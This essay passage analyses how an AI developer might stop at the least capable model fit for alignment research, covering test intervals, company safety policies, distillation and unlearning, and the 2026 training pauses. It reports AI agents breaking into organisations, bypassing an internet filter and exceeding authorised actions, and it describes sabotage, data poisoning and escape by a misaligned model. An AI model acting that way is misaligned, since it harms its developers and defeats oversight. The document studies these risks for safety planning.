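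Failures also tend to repeat, because reviewers who reject a correct but unfamiliar argument from one model will probably reject it from the next. Suppose half of developers have a good test, with a p of 0.9, and half have a poor one, with a p of 0.3. The average p is 0.6, but because developers with poor tests fail repeatedly, the average delay is 1.2 generations, compared with 0.67 if every developer had a p of 0.6. Developers with poor tests also cannot tell from the failures alone that the test is at fault.

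An easier test could shorten the delay but would be more likely to pass an inadequate model. Suppose the test passes an inadequate model 10% of the time, and the developer tries it on three such models before reaching the minimum. The table compares one test with two independent tests of the same quality, each with a p of 0.6.

| Rule | Chance that an adequate model passes | Expected extra generations | Chance that one of three inadequate models passes |
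|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 60% | 0.67 | 27% |
| Pass at least one of two | 84% | 0.19 | 47% |
| Pass both | 36% | 1.8 | 3% |

The best rule depends on which mistake is worse. Handing alignment research over to an inadequate AI could be catastrophic. A developer that fears this will choose the strict rule and accept nearly two extra generations, which is also dangerous if the steps between generations are long. The table assumes that the tests are independent. Two panels of reviewers with the same view of good alignment research would usually agree, so a second panel would change the figures very little. A developer would learn more by combining tests that fail for different reasons, such as expert grading and rediscovery from old data.

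## Smaller training steps and returning to a weaker model

Better tests make a developer less likely to train past an adequate model without noticing, but they don't eliminate the risk. Testing more often during training can limit how far the developer goes before it notices. The developer can also try to lower the minimum capability needed for alignment research by improving the skills that lag. If it has already gone too far, it may be able to return to a weaker model.

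### Testing during a run

Staff can test checkpoints during a training run and stop the run if the results are too strong. The step D in the overshoot formula is then the rise in capability between tests, which can be much smaller than the rise between finished models.

Companies have usually spaced such tests by effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as extra chips. If a developer tests each time effective compute grows by a factor of r, and the slope from the earlier regression holds, each step is about 6.5 × ln r points on Epoch's index. The figures are rough because the regression used ordinary training compute. The table assumes a run with ten times the compute of the previous model.

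| Growth in effective compute between tests | Rise between tests (points) | Tests in the run, including the finished model |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 3.1 | 5 |
| 2 times | 4.5 | 4 |
| 4 times | 9.0 | 2 |
| 6 times | 11.6 | 2 |

To keep its steps within a range 3 points wide, a developer would need to test at roughly every 1.6-fold increase in training compute and allow for the time that testing takes. The fictional company in *AI 2027* needs 150 days for a run of 10^28 operations. At a steady pace, it passes its previous model's 10^27 operations on day 15 and four times that on day 60. If it starts a one-month test on day 60 and keeps training, the model will have used 1.5 times as much compute by the time the results arrive, which is worth about 2.6 points. The company has to stop training during the test or lower its alarm threshold to leave a safety margin.

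Unfinished models are also hard to test. A checkpoint from pretraining hasn't been through reinforcement learning, so its raw scores understate its ability. Staff have to give each one a shortened version of the later training, which may still leave some ability hidden. Checkpoints from the reinforcement learning stage are easier to test because they already work as agents. AISI's two results for Mythos Preview came from testing of this kind.

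### What companies have promised

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, first published in September 2023, addressed the risk that the company, which trains models in discrete sizes, might pass a threshold it meant to stop short of. The thresholds concerned dangerous abilities, such as giving significant help to somebody building a biological weapon, rather than skill at research. Anthropic promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. It aimed to set the tests to trigger at a sixth of the effective compute at which the real danger would begin.

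In the worst case, a model has just under a sixth of the dangerous level of effective compute at one test and doesn't set off the alarm. The next test comes at four times that amount, about two thirds of the dangerous level, and sets off the alarm. Training can then continue through another 1.5-fold increase before the model becomes dangerous, which in the *AI 2027* example gives staff the month they need. If a model had crossed the threshold anyway, Anthropic would have locked down access to its weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), and its leaders would have decided whether to delete them.

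This scheme suits a company that only has to stay below a dangerous level. The alarm could go off anywhere between one sixth and four sixths of that level, a spread of about 9 points on Epoch's index, and stopping at the low end would only lose the company time. A developer that wants an adequate model also has to reach a minimum level, so testing at fourfold intervals works only if its acceptable range is at least about 9 points wide. Anthropic thought it might test at every doubling once the risks grew, but those steps would still be 4.5 points long.

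Anthropic gave up most of these numbers within about a year. In October 2024 it lengthened the three-month interval to six months because frequent tests had left its teams too little time to run thorough ones or improve their methods. It also dropped the sixfold margin because it judged that the science of testing couldn't support a precise figure. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the fourfold interval. If a model tested just below a threshold, the officer in charge could limit further training to a smaller increase until stronger security was in place.

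The 2025 version measured effective compute during pretraining and counted later improvements in calendar time, since Anthropic had no metric for them. At Epoch's trend of 14 points a year, six months of progress adds 7 points. A measure based on pretraining can also miss most of the later improvement, judging by OpenAI's perplexity figures.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, sets no compute interval. The company publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and an analysis within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed.

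One threshold in this version is close to the minimum adequate level. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI research appears to have doubled the pace of progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to build one, it promises to delay development until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. This is close to a commitment to pause near the minimum, but the threshold concerns AI research in general, so a model could cross it and still be poor at conceptual safety work. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances.

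Anthropic's reason for the condition is that if a careful company stops alone, the least careful ones set the pace. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, concludes that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments the company wouldn't follow. That is fair, but under the honest version a developer with close rivals has almost no obligation to stop.

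Google DeepMind has made a similar change. In May 2024 it aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) ties tests to events instead. The company assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it outside the company, and after each later round of post-training it checks whether the new version is materially more capable. It sets alert thresholds meant to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment, and may test more often if progress speeds up.

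Google DeepMind can continue training after reaching the critical level for AI research if it judges its security adequate. It requires further safeguards only for external release and high-risk internal use. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, objects that the company still relies on its own judgment, with little outside accountability.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine companies that state how often they will test their models and eight that give conditions for halting development. Anthropic and Google DeepMind are on both lists, and their current terms show how loose such commitments can be.

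### Lowering the minimum

Instead of taking smaller steps, a developer could make the target easier to reach. As mentioned earlier, Redwood Research proposes improving conceptual skill specifically. This would involve building benchmarks, collections of expert reasoning and training environments for questions without a quick right answer, and finding better ways to draw out the ability that models already have.

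Whether targeted work on conceptual skill helps depends on how much of the gain spreads to other skills. Suppose conceptual skill has to reach 100 and lags general capability by 10 points, so with ordinary progress an AI would be adequate only once its general capability reached 110. If targeted work raises conceptual skill by 6 points and a fraction ρ of that gain spreads to everything else, general capability rises by 6ρ, and the minimum general capability for an adequate AI falls to 110 − 6(1 − ρ). The last column assumes that one point on this scale equals one point on Epoch's index.

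| Share of the gain that spreads (ρ) | New minimum | Rise in general capability | General progress brought forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 104 | 0 | none |
| 0.4 | 106.4 | 2.4 | 2 months |
| 1 | 110 | 6 | 5 months |

If ρ is 0.4, the developer loses two months but can hand over to a noticeably weaker AI. If ρ is 1, it has only sped up AI progress, including its rivals' progress if it publishes its methods.

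Critics of the proposal expect a high ρ because poor judgment on messy questions also holds back ordinary AI research, so fixing it for alignment research would help both fields. They point out that prompting models to reason step by step, which seemed a harmless way to get better answers, led to reasoning models, which raised general capability. Training on logic puzzles has also improved scores on unrelated mathematics tests.

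Current models' uneven abilities, however, suggest that gains in one skill don't spread fully to others. GPT-6 Astra holds the record in mathematics but trails Claude Fable 5.1 in software. The spread may also be unequal between skills. Practice at coding may do little for philosophical judgment, while better judgment about weak evidence would help a model choose experiments in any field. So ρ is probably below 1 for conceptual training but well above zero, though nobody has measured it.

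Critics also object that a lack of trust, rather than a lack of skill, may hold up a handoff. Current models still flatter users and cheat on tasks, and a developer that can't trust its AI gains little if a less capable one would be skilled enough. The critics would rather work on alignment directly, and they expect models to gain the conceptual skill through scaling anyway. Redwood's plan needs both trust and skill, so the dispute is mainly about which is scarcer.

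The benefit also depends on whether the company stops training at the lower minimum. If it does, the handoff is safer and the company has more of its lead left for testing. If it instead trains until a fixed date and then hands the research over to whatever AI it has, that AI will be better at reasoning about strategy, including any strategy for deceiving its developer.

### Going back to a weaker model

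A developer that has overshot still has its older models and saved checkpoints. Suppose it saved a checkpoint at every 1.6-fold increase in effective compute, about 3 points apart. In the earlier overshoot table, a developer with steps of 4 points and one generation of delay always missed the range. With these checkpoints, it could return to one in or very near the range. It would only have to recognise which saved model was adequate, without having forecast the size of any step, and it could take as long to do this as its rivals allowed.

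The stronger model might help the developer rule out checkpoints that are too weak, but its judgment that a checkpoint is good enough would be harder to trust, as explained earlier.

A checkpoint needs more training before it can be used. A pretraining checkpoint needs its own reinforcement learning and alignment training, and the resulting model might again be above or below the range. A checkpoint from late in reinforcement learning needs much less work but may be barely weaker than the model the developer wants to replace.

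Developers often train models of several sizes with similar data and methods, and could hand alignment research over to a smaller one. The smaller model would probably share some of the larger model's faults, because similar data and rewards shaped both.

**Distillation** trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. A developer could use an overly capable model as the teacher and choose only examples of the kinds of work the student is meant to do. But the student might also learn things the developer didn't intend. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues had a teacher with some trait, such as a fondness for owls or misaligned behaviour, write only sequences of numbers. Students trained on the numbers picked up the trait, even after the researchers filtered out any references to it. The effect appeared only when teacher and student started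 from the same base model, so a developer that distrusts its strong model should distil into a student with a different base.

**Removing skills** is the least reliable of these methods when the developer tries it after training. In 2023 Anthropic assumed that an attacker could almost certainly undo safety training with less than 1% of a model's training cost. Most of the hidden skill in the locked models described earlier was also easy to recover.

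In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee, Foote and colleagues found the same weakness in an idealised case. They trained a model to imitate one that had never seen the unwanted material, and a few steps of fine-tuning still brought the skill back. When they trained a fresh network on the outputs of such a model, the skill mostly did not come back. A variant that adds random noise to a copy of the model before training it on the outputs was as robust as full retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% of the compute. Those comparisons used small language and arithmetic tasks.

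Leaving the material out also works better than removing it later. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text related to biological weapons out of the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on that subject, more than ten times as many as models that had learned it and then had it suppressed. The filtered models could still use the information when it was in the prompt.

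These results suggest that removed knowledge can stay removed if a developer is willing to train a new model. This helps much less against general overshoot, because what makes an AI too capable to hand over to is mostly reasoning, planning and speed of learning. A developer can't filter those out and still have an AI that can do alignment research.

### What the stronger model leaves behind

After a developer returns to a weaker model, the stronger model's weights still exist and could be stolen. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that a stolen model could keep improving. They describe a threshold at which AI agents could reach catastrophic capabilities within about a year, with less than 100 times the compute of a frontier training run and help from only a handful of people with ordinary technical skills. They don't know whether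 any AI will reach this threshold. If one does, a thief could improve it without a research team, and it could also improve after escaping by itself. Clymer and colleagues expect that defending against the best-resourced attackers would take years of work, so a company can't wait until it discovers an overshoot to begin.

Deleting the weights would keep them from being stolen. In 2025 Anthropic said it would do so if it could neither secure a model properly nor find an adequate interim measure, though it expected to need this rarely. The company would still have the data, the code and the knowledge of what worked, so it could train the model again. Deletion therefore protects against theft for roughly the length of a training run, and only if nobody steals the training recipe.

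Returning to a weaker model also doesn't undo what the stronger model did while staff were using it. Clymer and colleagues list ways a misaligned AI could sabotage its developer from inside the company, such as planting goals in the training data it writes, falsifying safety experiments or tampering with servers. If the strong model wrote data or code for the weaker one, the weaker one could be compromised too. The developer would have to trace everything the strong model wrote or changed, which could be nearly everything at companies where AI already writes most of the code.

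A company that returns to a weaker model also faces the temptation to use the stronger one again. Suppose a company has a model at 110, its nearest rival is at 104, and the company goes back to a model at 103 for its handoff. Its best model is still 6 points ahead, but the AI now in charge of its research is weaker than the rival's. As the rival gains ground each month, the stronger model becomes harder to leave unused, and managers can bring it back without the cost or delay of a training run.

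### The pauses of 2026

AI companies halted training and held back a model in 2026 for reasons related to behaviour and security. None did so to stop at the least capable AI that can do alignment research.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skill. OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says the company also kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments after its models broke into three real organisations during badly configured tests.

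OpenAI paused training again in September 2026. Press Trust of India traces the pause to 20 September, when an agent in a training run got around an internet filter and questioned an outside chatbot (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, September 2026). OpenAI ended that run and said it would pause other work in which its most capable models use tools. The Associated Press instead connects the pause to incidents over the summer (*OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, September 2026), though both accounts describe agents accessing things they weren't supposed to.

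Days later, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, September 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI did release a related model, GPT-6.1 Sol, in September.

OpenAI held back one model and offered a related one, which resembles the retreat described above, but it shelved Astra because the model misbehaved. A developer stopping at the minimum would have to hold back even a well-behaved model if it was more capable than the job required. OpenAI seems to have set no such limit, since it released the more capable GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks after the report.

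The pauses show that a company can halt its largest runs at short notice, but they required little sacrifice. At Epoch's trend, two weeks of progress adds about half a point, which is less than the uncertainty in any single score. A pause after a public break-in is also easier to explain to investors than one that follows good results. A pause at the minimum capability needed for alignment research would have to last months with nothing visibly wrong.

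### How long a lead lasts

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote his essay on restraint in a personal capacity, distinguishes "burning a lead" from "dropping out of the race". A company burning a lead slows down only as long as it can without falling behind. One that drops out accepts falling behind, perhaps to put its resources into safety research it can give away. The difficulty with burning a lead is that the lead may be very short if everyone else is racing.

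In September 2026 the leading developer would have had very little time before a competitor caught up. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by two points on Epoch's index, which is about seven weeks of progress at the trend rate and less than the few months people would need to prepare a handoff. The index is too imprecise to measure a gap that small, and unreleased models may be further apart or closer together. But Anthropic's promise to delay requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, and no company with so small a lead could have had that evidence.

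So a long stop at the minimum probably requires rivals to slow down too. Carlsmith argues that this situation may be closer to a stag hunt, where each side does best by doing what the other does, than to the prisoner's dilemma people often assume, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In his example, two countries could build superintelligence. The chance of extinction is 50% if your country rushes ahead, 60% if the other gets there first, and 10% if both hold back. If the other side is rushing, you have a strong reason to rush as well.

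Suppose you think a shared world would be worse than one your country leads. Give extinction a value of 0, a world led by your country a value of 1, and the shared world that follows mutual restraint a value of s. Rushing alone is then worth 0.5 and holding back is worth 0.9s, so racing makes sense only if you think the shared world is less than about 0.56 times as good as one your country leads.

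This reasoning only holds if both sides believe something like those numbers. Carlsmith accepts that a player who thinks the danger is imaginary will rush regardless and won't want an agreement. The heads of the leading companies are split in this way. Dario Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", from September, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation.

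Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to match that commitment, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (ANI, September 2026). *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (ETV Bharat, September 2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg had implied an industry-wide slowdown wasn't needed.

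The evaluators are the easiest of Amodei's measures to accept because they don't require a company to slow down. They could still help with the stag hunt problem. If outsiders could confirm that a rival had stopped at a given level, a company would have less reason to assume that the rival was still advancing and to hurry in response. But neither company promised to stop at any particular level, and the evaluators would have no stopping point to verify until somebody did.

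Carlsmith is more hopeful about regulation within one country, since governments already make private companies meet safety standards for aircraft and nuclear power. He doubts that a single long pause is the right model, and would prefer standards that apply again at each new level of capability and adjust if projects outside the agreement start catching up. Such rules would relieve a developer near the minimum capability of pressure from domestic competitors. How long it could stop would then depend on its country's lead over developers abroad, and on whether those developers had stolen the model it was trying not to use.
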